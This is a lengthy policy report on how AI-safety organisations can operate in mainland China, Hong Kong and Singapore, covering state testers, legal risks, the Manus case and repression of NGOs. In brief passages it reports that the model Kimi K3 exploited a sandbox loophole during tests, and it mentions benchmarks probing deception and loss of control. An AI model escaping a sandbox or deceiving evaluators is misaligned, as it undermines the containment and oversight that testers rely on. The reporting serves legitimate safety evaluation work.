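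Concordia's newsletter closely follows the standards committee TC260. One issue names the five leaders of the new working group, none of them from Concordia, but does not mention whether Concordia is a member. It also describes Concordia's recent research and events, but no contracts with AI companies.

When Concordia describes its own work in the newsletter, it does not say who funds it or what its legal form is, and the label "social enterprise" does not settle the legal form. Many small organisations leave these details out of a newsletter, so the omission is not evidence of a hidden sponsor. A partner or donor should still ask which entity would sign an agreement, and how much of Concordia's income comes from governments, AI companies and foreign foundations.

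Concordia points out gaps in official work in measured language, without attacking the officials responsible. In an issue from the winter of 2025–26, it observed that China's white paper on arms control discussed the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but left out other ways to misuse AI for weapons or cyberattacks (AI Safety in China). In another issue, it noted that the first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not emerging frontier risks (AI Safety in China).

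Concordia's record is the best evidence that people outside the state can organise around AI safety in Beijing, but one organisation's experience does not show how many others tried and failed. Concordia also differs from most of the groups that officials have closed, because it talks mainly to experts, works with state institutions and does not ask the public to pressure anyone.

### State-linked testers and unnamed models

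CAICT, one of the most prominent state-linked testers, launched an AI safety benchmark in 2024 to test whether models produce harmful content, withstand attempts to break their safeguards and behave safely in applications. In February 2026 it extended the benchmark to frontier risks, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for industries such as energy and finance.

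CAICT may announce a test without running it or publishing the results. Its published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and the security of coding models. Its first results of 2026 were about agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new benchmark, and according to Concordia's newsletter, it was unclear when the rest would follow.

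CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and readers still learn how common a fault is. But a hospital choosing between two models cannot tell from the results which is worse, and outside researchers cannot check the results. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) presents safety as a "kernel" inside the "flywheel" of development, which helps explain why CAICT would rather help companies improve than embarrass them.

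Other state-linked bodies handle results differently. The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes findings about dangerous capabilities, as it did in its 2025 risk report. Zeng Yi's Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance works much like a safety institute for the city. In early 2026 it released a security audit tool for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that had spread quickly in China. State backing therefore does not always lead to secrecy, though CAICT and the Shanghai laboratory both decide for themselves what to release.

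### What independence would mean

An organisation can be independent in one respect and not in another. Someone judging a partner could ask:

- who pays for its work
- who appoints its leaders and can remove them
- who chooses the questions it studies
- whether it can publish findings that a sponsor dislikes
- whether it can criticise the government
- whether it can refuse an official request

The table applies the first five tests to four of these bodies. The entries on CAICT's and the Shanghai laboratory's leaders and research questions are inferences from their place in the state system.

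| Test | CnAISDA | CAICT | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Its members' own budgets | Mainly a state institute's income | State backing | Not stated in its newsletter |
| Appointments | Experts from member institutions | The industry ministry has the final say | State authorities have the final say | Its founder runs it |
| Choice of questions | Broad positions, no tests | Its own, within the ministry's priorities | Its own, within state priorities | Apparently its own |
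| Unwelcome findings | None of its own | Published, mostly without names | Published for many models | Published as trends |
| Criticism of government | None known | None known | None known | Points out gaps, politely |

The source of an organisation's money matters because funders can stop paying. Chinese state money, company money and foreign money each create a different dependence. A laboratory funded entirely by AI developers might be independent of the ministries but still unable to publish results that damage the developers. Foreign grants could make it independent of both, but officials would trust it less. Several small funders are safer than one large one, although a new group may not have that choice.

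Control over appointments is harder for outsiders to see. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials, so the head of a university centre ultimately answers to someone the Party has approved. Private groups choose their own directors but may still have to consult a Party branch.

State bodies can choose their research questions freely within limits that are rarely written down. CAICT's decision to test for deception and loss of control is evidence that research on frontier risks is now allowed. None of the four bodies is known to have published a study of how Chinese police or the armed forces use AI, and a researcher who wanted to study that probably could not do so at any of them.

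Even a private company may lose control over what it publishes. The AI developer Z.ai ran a public ledger of software flaws that one of its models had found, and said it listed only flaws that were already public. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Z.ai later removed the ledger and said future findings would go to state databases. Chinese rules also require organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville notes that American law has no comprehensive requirement for public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed their own incidents.

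According to The Korea Times, the American company Frontier Security reported that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had exploited a loophole in a sandbox during cybersecurity tests. Foreign testers can publish such a finding without the developer's goodwill or a Chinese regulator's approval. A Beijing group that needed both would have to weigh the risk of losing them against the value of naming the model.

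Scholars can criticise the government's record if they present the criticism as advice. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, wrote that China lacked adequate ways to assess open-source models and track their spread, and proposed a permanent national centre to do this. Their criticism of current policy was much milder than Unirule's attacks on the country's leaders, and their proposal would give officials a new institution to run.

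No organisation in mainland China could pass the last test in full. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they learn about it secret. Anyone who obstructs that work can be detained for up to 15 days, or prosecuted if the conduct is a crime. Chinese officials point out that the law also requires intelligence agencies to respect human rights and lawful interests. Britain can also order companies to help its agencies in secret, but a judicial commissioner must approve the order.

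Because of the duty of secrecy, a foreign partner may never learn whether a Chinese organisation has received such a request. No public record shows how often the agencies make these requests, or whether they have ever approached an AI-safety group. A Chinese group should not promise to refuse them, because it could not lawfully keep the promise. It can promise to collect only what a project needs, and its partners can avoid sending it confidential material.

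### Influence and silence

People who work inside the system argue that policy in China changes through access. The political scientist Andrew Mertha made an academic version of this argument in his 2009 paper "Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0". He found that rivalry between Chinese agencies let journalists, activists and dissatisfied officials influence decisions about large dams, especially when they described the problem in a way that won allies. Singer and colleagues describe a similar process in AI, where well-connected experts brought ideas from international meetings into Chinese institutions.

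In 2021 an expert body chaired by Xue Lan published ethical norms that called for AI to remain always under human control, and Xi used almost the same words five years later. After companies made safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, a Chinese industry alliance produced its own version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. Since 2019 a Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. The talks helped prepare the first official meeting on AI between the Chinese and US governments, in Geneva in 2024, according to *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026).

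Insiders have also voiced alarm in public. At a government-backed conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao said that without action "we are going to be eliminated" by the new systems. In January 2026 the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng Yi about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence. In September Tsinghua published a Chinese translation of an article by Xiao Qian, deputy director of its security centre, urging the two governments to work together on AI safety.

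These episodes do not prove that the experts caused the change. Geopolitechs is more sceptical and thinks academic debate has limited influence on policy. "Controllable" AI was a common official phrase long before Xi's speech. Events may also have influenced policy more than argument did. When OpenClaw spread in early 2026, the industry ministry's vulnerability database, the cybersecurity emergency team and the Ministry of State Security all issued warnings within about two months. Foreign policy gave Beijing another reason to act, since China and the United States had agreed in May to open official talks on AI, as Concordia described in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in AI Safety in China.

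The critics mainly object that insiders keep their access by avoiding some subjects. In 2002 the literary scholar Perry Link compared Chinese censorship to a snake coiled in a chandelier, which seldom moves but leads the people below to adjust what they say without being ordered to. This self-censorship is hard to measure, because there is no public record of the reports people decided not to write. It may also mislead outsiders. If every respected Chinese expert criticises American companies and none criticises a Chinese ministry, foreign readers may conclude that Chinese regulation has no serious faults.

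The evidence that insiders influence policy is strongest for vocabulary and dialogue, and weaker for rules that bind developers. Concordia's newsletter reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had acknowledged the risk of losing control of advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. The revised Cybersecurity Law now has a clause on AI (AI Safety in China), but the clause is general and falls well short of requiring developers to stop training a dangerous model. Two influential groups of legal scholars want a national AI law to cover extreme risks, but the government has not said when it might pass one.

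Officials may need outside experts for some time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither Beijing nor Washington has a single structure that combines the ability to test models with authority over national security. A group that can explain a test result to both engineers and diplomats would be useful in Beijing, even if it could not publish everything it knew.

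How much an organisation loses by staying out of politics depends on its purpose. A laboratory that wants ministries to adopt a better test for deceptive models loses little, but a group that wants to hold the state to account for how it uses AI would have to abandon its purpose. An organisation with both aims would do better to drop one or pursue it through a separate body abroad, because officials would judge its technical work by its criticism of the state.

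### Terms for a joint project with a state body

A small laboratory may get its first chance at influence when a body such as CAICT asks it to contribute tests. It should try to agree the terms in writing before the work starts, while it can still decline. The most important term is the right to publish its own method, because other researchers can then repeat the test even if CAICT withholds the names of the models.

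Anonymous results are a reasonable concession for a limited time. The laboratory could agree not to name a model until the developer has had several months to fix the fault, and ask to publish the name after that. If CAICT insists on permanent anonymity, the laboratory could still accept if its aim is to improve the benchmark. It should refuse if it has told its donors or the public that it holds companies to account.

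It should also keep the right to remove its name from a report whose conclusions it disputes. CAICT might reject that clause, and a laboratory with no other income would find it hard to turn down the contract. It is therefore better to start with one paid test and keep other work going than to rely on a single ministry's institute for most of its salaries.

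## Working from Singapore, Hong Kong or further away

An AI-safety organisation that keeps its office, money and staff outside mainland China needs no supervising unit and no Party branch. It can take grants from any foundation, name a Chinese company whose model failed a test, and criticise a ministry in public. It loses much of this freedom when it holds an event, pays a grant or employs someone in the mainland.

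### What a base abroad changes

The Foreign NGO Law applies to activities in the mainland wherever the organiser is based, so a Singapore charity that runs a workshop in Shanghai must arrange a police filing just as a British one would. If the charity pays a researcher to work from home in Beijing, the police could treat this as a breach of Article 9 of the law.

An organisation teaching online from Singapore would have to handle its mainland students' data under Chinese rules, because the Personal Information Protection Law covers foreign organisations that offer services to people in the mainland. If the course led into a membership scheme, the ban on recruiting members in the mainland might also apply. No published decision settles either point.

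Chinese researchers who attend a meeting abroad remain subject to their employers' rules and to Chinese law on secrets and technology. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States. Organisers therefore have a good reason to hold meetings outside the United States.

A group can also lose access to China without ever having worked there. In March 2021, after the European Union and Britain imposed sanctions on Chinese officials, Beijing barred several European scholars and institutions from travelling to China or doing business with it. 80,000 Hours notes that they included the Mercator Institute for China Studies.

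### A 5,000-dollar organisation in Singapore

In spring 2025 two researchers tried to set up a small non-profit in Singapore to connect Western and Chinese work on AI safety. Yuanyuan Sun had been a machine-learning engineer and Jeffery Wang a policy researcher at ByteDance in Beijing. Sun asked for about 5,000 US dollars to establish the organisation, and more for a month of work in the city, in an appeal on the grant-making site Manifund titled *AI Governance Exchange (focus on China, AI safety), Seed Funding*.

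| Item | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Incorporation and legal advice | 2,000 |
| Nominee director | 1,500 |
| Company secretary, bookkeeping and help with the first audit | 1,000 |
| Virtual registered office | 500 |
| **Cost of setting up** | **5,000** |
| Travel and accommodation | 3,000 |
| Shared office for two people | 2,000 |
| Local transport, meals and incidentals | 1,000 |
| Small workshops and meetings | 1,000 |
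| Optional pay for two people for one month | 8,000 |
| **Cost of the extra month** | **7,000 to 15,000** |

The founders chose a company limited by guarantee, a common non-profit form that has members instead of shareholders. Singapore requires every company to have a director who lives there, so founders who live elsewhere can appoint a nominee director. The director, the secretary and the office are yearly expenses. The 5,000 dollars included no salaries, and the founders were living on their savings.

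The founders wanted a legal entity so they could apply for larger grants and charge for their work. They turned down fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity holds a project's money, because they thought it would require them to register in the United States. They expected a Singapore base to keep them independent of the American and Chinese governments and let them do work that Chinese organisations found too sensitive. They planned to teach Chinese AI companies about the European Union's code of practice, show Chinese policymakers what dangerous AI capabilities look like, and advise Western groups that wanted to set up hotlines with China.

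The argument for neutrality is sound for meetings in Singapore, which researchers from both countries can usually attend. It is weaker for the rest of the plan. For example, a demonstration for officials in Beijing would still need a police filing.

The appeal raised $12,365, enough to set up the organisation and pay for the extra month without salaries. About ten months after Manifund approved the project, its page still listed the grant as active, but the founders had not reported there what they had achieved with the money. It is unclear whether they incorporated. Many small projects never publish a report, so the lack of one does not show that this project failed.

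Concordia AI was already established in Beijing when it opened an office in Singapore. In July 2025 it published a report on AI safety in Singapore, and it later presented the findings at a public event, which its *AI Governance in Singapore* describes. The panel included Vanessa Wilfred, an official at the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) who helped found Singapore's AI safety institute. The report's co-author Jonathan Lee, who works for Concordia in Singapore, previously worked on foreign affairs and defence in the Singapore government. A newcomer with a virtual office would struggle to match these connections. But Concordia still has staff in Beijing, so its Singapore office probably has to be almost as careful as they are about criticising Chinese officials.

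Small groups can also use meetings that the Singapore government already runs. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange* describes the 2025 gathering that led to the Singapore Consensus. Its participants included the head of safe AI at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Tsinghua researcher and OpenAI's head of safety systems, according to the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI 2025). AI Safety Connect's *Frontier Labs AI Safety Workshop* describes a closed meeting that a private organiser held with IMDA, with Zeng Yi's Beijing institute as one of its partners. A Chinese laboratory would probably approve a trip to a meeting like this more readily than one to an event run by an unknown charity.

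### Singapore's own limits

Singapore also acts against foreign influence. In 2017 it expelled Huang Jing, an American professor at its main public policy school, saying that Huang had worked with a foreign country's intelligence agents to influence Singapore's foreign policy. Officials did not name the country, and Huang denied the accusation.

The Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 makes it a crime to act covertly or deceptively for a foreign principal in ways that harm Singapore's interests, including by interfering in its politics. The maximum sentence is 14 years. The government can also order internet companies to block content. It may designate people and organisations as "politically significant", who must then report large donations and their foreign affiliations. In 2024 it designated Philip Chan, a businessman who had attended China's annual legislative meetings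 as an overseas delegate.

An AI-safety group that publishes its funders and works openly faces little risk from the criminal offence. The power to designate organisations is broader, because the Act's definition of a political end includes trying to change a law or a government decision. A foreign-funded group that lobbied Singapore over its AI rules could therefore have to report its donors. Critics, including local civil society groups, objected that such definitions could cover ordinary academic work and advocacy.

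Singapore would also be a poor base for a protest movement. Even one person demonstrating for a cause generally needs a police permit, and foreigners may not take part in protests without one.

### Hong Kong after the security laws

Hong Kong has its own courts and company law, strong university AI departments, and much easier travel to the mainland. But a Hong Kong charity still counts as "overseas" under the Foreign NGO Law, and it is subject to security laws that a Singapore charity does not face.

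Beijing imposed the National Security Law on Hong Kong on 30 June 2020, after a year of mass protests. The law punishes secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with life imprisonment for the most serious cases. Collusion includes giving national-security intelligence to a foreign organisation, and asking a foreign country to impose sanctions or take other hostile action against China or Hong Kong. Under Article 38, the law also applies to non-residents acting outside Hong Kong.

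Some AI-safety groups in Washington support American limits on selling advanced chips to China. A Hong Kong group that urged the US government to tighten those limits would risk prosecution for collusion. Any international organisation with a Hong Kong office would have to consider this before its American staff took a position on chips.

In March 2024 Hong Kong's legislature passed the Safeguarding National Security Ordinance. Among other offences, it punishes external interference with up to 14 years in prison. A person commits this offence by working with an "external force" and using improper means, such as threats or deliberate misrepresentation, to influence government policy or achieve certain other effects. External forces include foreign governments and foreign organisations that pursue political ends. A signed policy paper that names its foreign funder would not obviously involve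 improper means. However, the ordinance also protects secrets about science and technology, and it lets the security secretary ban an organisation from operating in the city.

The Hong Kong government says that these laws restored stability, target a very small minority and do not affect normal international exchange, and it points to similar laws in Britain and Singapore. Laboratories and trade associations have continued to work in Hong Kong. No AI-safety organisation is known to have faced a case under either law.

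Rights groups have fared much worse. Amnesty International closed its two Hong Kong offices in 2021, saying the security law made it impossible to work freely. The alliance that organised the city's annual vigil for the Tiananmen dead disbanded that September, weeks after police accused it of being a foreign agent and demanded information about its members and finances. A court jailed three of its organisers for refusing. The city's highest court quashed their convictions in March 2025, more than three years after the alliance disbanded. Since 2021 the tax authority has also said it will no longer recognise a charity that supports activities contrary to national security.

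A Hong Kong base therefore makes most sense for technical research inside one of the city's universities. An independent policy group would have shorter journeys to mainland laboratories, but it would lose much of the freedom to speak, which is the main reason for leaving the mainland.

### What the Manus case showed

Manus makes AI agents that carry out tasks such as building websites. Its founders started the company in China, took money from the American investor Benchmark, and moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion.

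China's commerce ministry began reviewing the sale in January 2026. In March the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, summoned two of the founders from Singapore to Beijing, questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them not to leave China, according to *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* (The Straits Times, citing the Financial Times). Manus affiliates were still registered in China at the time.

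On 27 April the commission barred the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. Chan, Leung and Chan (2026) reported in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* that the commission's one-line statement did not name Meta. State television said the next day that China was prohibiting "washing-style" overseas expansion, in which a company takes on a foreign identity to escape Chinese oversight.

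Analysts quoted in The Straits Times' *What China’s blocking of Manus deal means for its AI start-ups* disagreed about how far the decision reaches. Dan Wang of Eurasia Group said the road was "over" for Chinese technology companies that disguised themselves as Singaporean. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong called Manus an extreme outlier, because most Chinese firms that expand abroad also keep an openly Chinese headquarters. Wong may be right about typical companies, but a safety group that built its tools in Beijing and then relaunched itself as neutral in Singapore would look more like Manus than like them.

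Manus and Meta complied. They separated their operations in May, and the founders and earlier investors bought the company back for 2 billion dollars. The company recovered, but Chinese investors replaced the American ones. Tencent took over Benchmark's stake and became the largest outside investor, and regulators refused to let new investors join the purchase, according to The Business Times' *Manus eyes US$4 billion value in first round since Meta breakup*. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reported that Manus was hiring to build products for the Chinese market. The two founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, and Manus raised more than 500 million dollars in October, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars*.

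The order against Manus over its sale to Meta came from the office that reviews foreign investment, and a non-profit has no shares to sell. But China's export rules and the outbound-investment rules in force since July do not depend on such a sale. A researcher who developed a testing system at a Beijing university may need permission to take it to a new group in Singapore. The researcher would be safer starting with public code and writing the rest abroad. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI firms in Singapore, expects more Chinese founders to leave China early for similar reasons.

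Beijing has the most leverage over people who have to return to China. *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that, under border rules in effect since 15 September 2026, Chinese citizens can be barred from leaving the country if they break technology export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security. Citizens who commit a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. An offshore group should discuss these risks with Chinese staff before assigning them sensitive work, and should never press them to travel home on its behalf.

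### Dialogues run from abroad

Some foreign organisers work with senior Chinese scientists without an office in the mainland. The best-known example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings run by the Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit. The founding members of IDAIS include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Yoshua Bengio, and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, joined later meetings.

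Each session has a host with local standing. According to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, hosted the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai. Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the fifth meeting in London. Choosing Chinese hosts for some sessions makes it easier for mainland scientists to attend, but puts the foreign organiser back under mainland law for those days.

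Each meeting mainly produces a signed statement. The first, from Oxford in 2023, asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Beijing in 2024, the participants listed red lines, such as AI systems copying themselves without human approval. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* reported that the London declaration asked states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua publicised the declaration, which suggests that the university saw no political risk in its professors signing.

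The organisers' admirers compare the series with the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024) credits Pugwash with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and later agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Even the test ban treaty came six years after the first Pugwash meeting in 1957, and it needed two governments that had decided to negotiate.

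International meetings may already have influenced Chinese policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) history of CnAISDA argues that Chinese participation in international exchanges made AI safety legitimate as a possible policy priority, though one ranked below economic growth. Its main examples, the Bletchley summit and the 2023 statement on extinction, were not part of IDAIS.

The signatories are mostly academics and cannot commit DeepSeek, Alibaba or any ministry to a red line, or inspect a model to see whether its developer has respected one. Asia Society warned that even the official talks between the two governments could end up as "a channel rather than a process". Participants in a private dialogue have even less power to follow up on their conclusions.

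Smaller meetings can deal with practical matters that a joint declaration leaves out. On 10 March 2026, Safe AI Forum researchers met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare how the United States and China regulate frontier AI, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. At the end of a workshop attended by one of the forum's researchers, participants discussed future joint work and reached preliminary agreement on next steps, according to Fudan University.

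Chinese scholars also speak at events in Washington. On 30 April Xue Lan and Zeng Yi took part in a public meeting on existential risk that Senator Bernie Sanders held on Capitol Hill, according to Tsinghua University (2026). There they could speak directly to an audience in American politics, but Sanders is well outside the party in power.

Organising such meetings can make it harder to get government work at home. 80,000 Hours reports that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, may make an American security clearance harder to get, and that some Western governments may reject applicants with a background in China. Working with Z.ai, Huawei or SenseTime is more sensitive because all three are on an American trade restriction list.

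### Comparing the locations

The table assumes a small non-profit that does technical and policy work and wants regular contact with Chinese laboratories. Except for Sun's budget for Singapore, the entries are judgements based on the laws and cases above. The last two columns concern the Chinese and American governments.

| Base | Legal exposure | Access to Chinese laboratories | Cost | Credibility in Beijing | Credibility in Washington |
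|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Highest | Best, once a host or sponsor agrees | Little for a university centre, much more for an independent office | Good if it avoids politics | Low |
| Hong Kong | High for policy work, lower for university research | Good | High rents and salaries | Fairly good | Low |
| Singapore | Moderate | Good at events, limited between them | About $5,000 to set up, plus high living costs | Good | Fairly good |
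| London | Low | Depends on visits and invitations | Cheap to register, high salaries | Fair | Good |
| Washington or San Francisco | Low for speech, higher for technology transfers | Weakest | High salaries | Low, especially after calls for a slowdown | Best |

Singapore suits a group whose main work is bringing people together. A group that mainly tests open-weight models can do that from London and would gain little from moving closer to China. One that campaigns for tighter chip controls should stay in a country where such campaigning is a normal part of politics, and accept that it may lose its Chinese contacts.

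A group that wants both regular contact and freedom to criticise could try dividing the work between two organisations with separate staff, boards and funding. If, for example, an organisation in Singapore and a campaign in Washington list the same directors, Chinese officials will probably treat them as one.

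## How the state acts against organisations and their staff

An organisation can protect its money and its right to publish by working from abroad, but Chinese officials can still act against anyone who lives in the mainland or travels there. The table lists their measures roughly from mildest to most severe, though officials need not follow that order and often use several at once.

| Measure | Who applies it | Legal basis |
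|---|---|---|
| Informal talk | Police, state security, civil affairs officials, employers | Often none cited |
| Pressure through a landlord or university | Any office with influence over them | Usually a lease or an employer's own rules |
| Tax, fire or licensing inspection | The agency for that field | Ordinary tax, safety and business law |
| Refused renewal | Sponsors, civil affairs, police, immigration | Wide discretion under registration and visa rules |
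| Ban as an illegal social organisation | Civil affairs | The 2025 measures on illegal social organisations |
| Penalties on foreign groups | Police | Foreign NGO Law, Articles 45 to 50 |
| Exit ban | Courts, police, ministries, provincial governments | Exit and Entry Administration Law and a 2026 regulation |
| Residential surveillance | Police or state security | Criminal Procedure Law |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors and courts | Criminal Law |

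### Pressure without a formal penalty

Since 2016 civil affairs bureaus have had trial rules for "admonishment meetings" with registered groups. ICNL lists these rules among the main regulations for the sector. The Foreign NGO Law lets police interview the representatives of a foreign office. Officers who invite someone for "tea" may cite no legal power, but ignoring them can be risky. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC) reports that officers told Cheng Xiaofeng, a former policeman in Hunan province, not to go out around 4 June 2024, the anniversary of the Tiananmen killings. Cheng attended a commemorative gathering anyway, and police detained him the next month for "picking quarrels".

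Officials can also put pressure on events abroad through people who visit China. HRIC (2026), a weekly brief from Human Rights in China, describes one example. Yang Fenggang, a sociologist at Purdue University, was due to speak at a Catholic conference in Houston this summer. Yang said that two Chinese officials had approached the organising association's chair in Shanghai and demanded that Yang be dropped from the programme. The association withdrew the invitation shortly before the event.

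Landlords and employers can do more damage than a warning. In 2012 several centres for migrant workers in Shenzhen lost their premises when landlords ended their leases early, in some cases after official inspections. Tsinghua University suspended the law professor Xu Zhangrun in 2019, after he criticised the abolition of presidential term limits, and dismissed him in 2020. A safety laboratory inside a university is especially exposed to such pressure because the university controls its salaries, rooms and computers.

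Officials used tax law against the Open Constitution Initiative, a legal aid and research group in Beijing that had registered as a company. In July 2009 tax authorities fined it about 1.4 million yuan, partly over a grant from Yale University. Civil affairs officials then closed its research centre as an unregistered organisation, and police detained its co-founder, Xu Zhiyong, for several weeks. Inspectors could use a similar pretext against an AI-safety company that recorded a donation as the wrong kind of income. Accurate accounts would remove that pretext, but officials could still have a motive to inspect the company.

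The sponsor of a foreign group's office can delay approving its activity plan for the next year, and an immigration office can decline to extend its director's work permit. These actions may not look like sanctions. Neither body has to accuse the group of anything, so the group may have no decision to challenge.

### Bans and the Foreign NGO Law

Police may get involved when a civil affairs bureau bans an unregistered group. During the six-month campaign of 2023, the authorities shut 164 websites and apps and detained more than 160 suspected criminals, according to the CECC. Officials use these campaigns against swindlers as well as advocates, so the figures do not show how often members of a harmless unregistered club are detained.

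The Beijing police's English text of the Foreign NGO Law provides for warnings, orders to stop work, confiscation, short detention and loss of registration, but not fines. Even purely administrative breaches under Article 45, such as failing to update registered details or submit an annual plan, can in serious cases lead to a group losing its office and being barred from the mainland for five years. Its chief representative cannot represent any other foreign non-profit in the mainland during that period.

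Police investigating a suspected breach may enter the office, copy its files, seize property and shut the premises. If they order the office to stop work, they also take its registration certificate, financial documents and official seal. Chinese organisations use their seals to sign contracts and authorise payments, so an office without one may be unable to pay its staff. Foreign employees can be ordered to leave the country or deported, while Chinese employees remain in China and may still face the police investigation.

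### Residential surveillance and three criminal charges

"Residential surveillance at a designated location" is, despite its name, a form of detention outside the ordinary jail system. Under the Criminal Procedure Law, investigators may hold a person suspected of endangering national security for up to six months before formal arrest, in a place the investigators choose. They must normally notify the family within 24 hours, but they need not say where the person is. In national security cases, a lawyer needs the investigators' permission to meet the suspect. Former detainees describe isolation, constant watch by guards and, in some cases, torture, while the government presents the measure as a milder alternative to arrest.

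Under Article 105 of the Criminal Law, ringleaders in a plot to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system face between ten years and life in prison, and active participants face three to ten years. Inciting subversion through "rumours, slander" or other means carries up to five years, or more for ringleaders and in serious cases. Neither offence requires violence. Under Article 106, the punishment is heavier if the accused colluded with foreign organisations or individuals.

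Under Article 107, funding subversion and similar crimes carries up to five years in prison, or longer in serious cases. The charge depends on what the recipient did with the money, so a grant for testing models is well outside the article. A foundation that also pays Chinese activists is closer to the offence, and its staff in Beijing may be the only people the police can reach.

A technical group has most reason to study Article 111, which punishes anyone who steals, buys or unlawfully supplies state secrets or intelligence for a foreign organisation or individual. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison, but minor cases carry up to five years and the most serious carry up to life. Article 113 also allows the death penalty where the harm to the state is exceptionally serious. "Intelligence" includes some unpublished, unclassified material, so a researcher with no political aim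 could face this charge, for example over a confidential report on how the armed forces use a model.

### Who paid in the known cases

Peter Dahlin, a Swede, co-founded a group in Beijing that trained and supported lawyers who took cases against officials. It used a company registered in Hong Kong and relied on foreign grants. In January 2016 state security officers detained him for 23 days, suspected of having funded crimes that endangered national security. State television broadcast a confession that Dahlin later said officers had scripted. The authorities deported him and barred him from returning for ten years. Wang Quanzhang, a Chinese lawyer who had helped found the group, spent more than three years in custody before a court in 2019 sentenced him to four and a half years for subversion.

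An AI-safety charity could have the same funding and legal structure as Dahlin's organisation but do different work. Its work would be closer to his if it trained activists or paid for lawsuits against ministries. The difference between the two men's punishments matters to any foreign director, who may be planning for deportation while a Chinese colleague faces years in prison.

Changsha Funeng was a small group in Hunan province that fought discrimination against people with disabilities, HIV and hepatitis B, partly through lawsuits and requests for government information. State security officers detained three of its staff, Cheng Yuan, Liu Dazhi and Wu Gejianxiong, in July 2019. A court tried them in secret and sentenced them to five, three and two years in prison, respectively, for subversion. Their families learned of the sentences only afterwards. Officers also placed Cheng's wife, Shi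 Minglei, under residential surveillance, although she did not work for the group.

This case is worrying for small organisations because the staff did ordinary legal work and did not call for a change of government. Their work had little in common with that of a laboratory that publishes technical papers, but it was much closer to what an AI-safety group would be doing if it filed information requests about police surveillance systems or backed whistleblowers in court.

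Xu Zhiyong and Ding Jiaxi led the New Citizens' Movement, a loose network that called for constitutional government and asked officials to disclose their wealth. In December 2019 they met about 20 lawyers and activists in Xiamen. Police began detaining participants later that month, and in February 2020 Xu published an essay urging Xi Jinping to resign. In April 2023 a court in Shandong province sentenced Xu to 14 years and Ding to 12 for subversion. Xu's partner, Li Qiaochu, also went to prison, and Human Rights in China reported this August that officials had repeatedly blocked the couple's application to marry. The New Citizens' Movement sought political change, which a technical safety group does not.

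Private meetings can also form part of a criminal case. In June 2024 a court in Guangzhou sentenced the women's rights advocate Huang Xueqin to five years in prison and the labour advocate Wang Jianbing to three and a half for inciting subversion. According to CECC, prosecutors accused them of using foreign messaging apps to organise gatherings at Wang's home and stir up discontent. They had also attended training in non-violent activism run by foreign non-profits. Weekly discussions of alignment papers would cover a different subject but could look similar from outside, particularly if foreign organisers ran them on a foreign app.

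Of these cases, the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for clients, is the closest in its methods. In March 2023 the authorities raided its Beijing office and detained all five employees, who were Chinese. The Foreign Ministry said the company was suspected of illegal business operations. That summer Beijing's statistics bureau imposed penalties of about 10.7 million yuan on the company for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval. In March 2025 the company announced that the five employees had been released.

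Mintz had no political programme, but it gathered information for people abroad. A safety organisation does the same if it interviews engineers about unreleased models or surveys Chinese scientists for a foreign funder. It should find out whether any survey it plans needs official approval or a licensed Chinese firm, because the rules on foreign-related surveys apply even to harmless questions.

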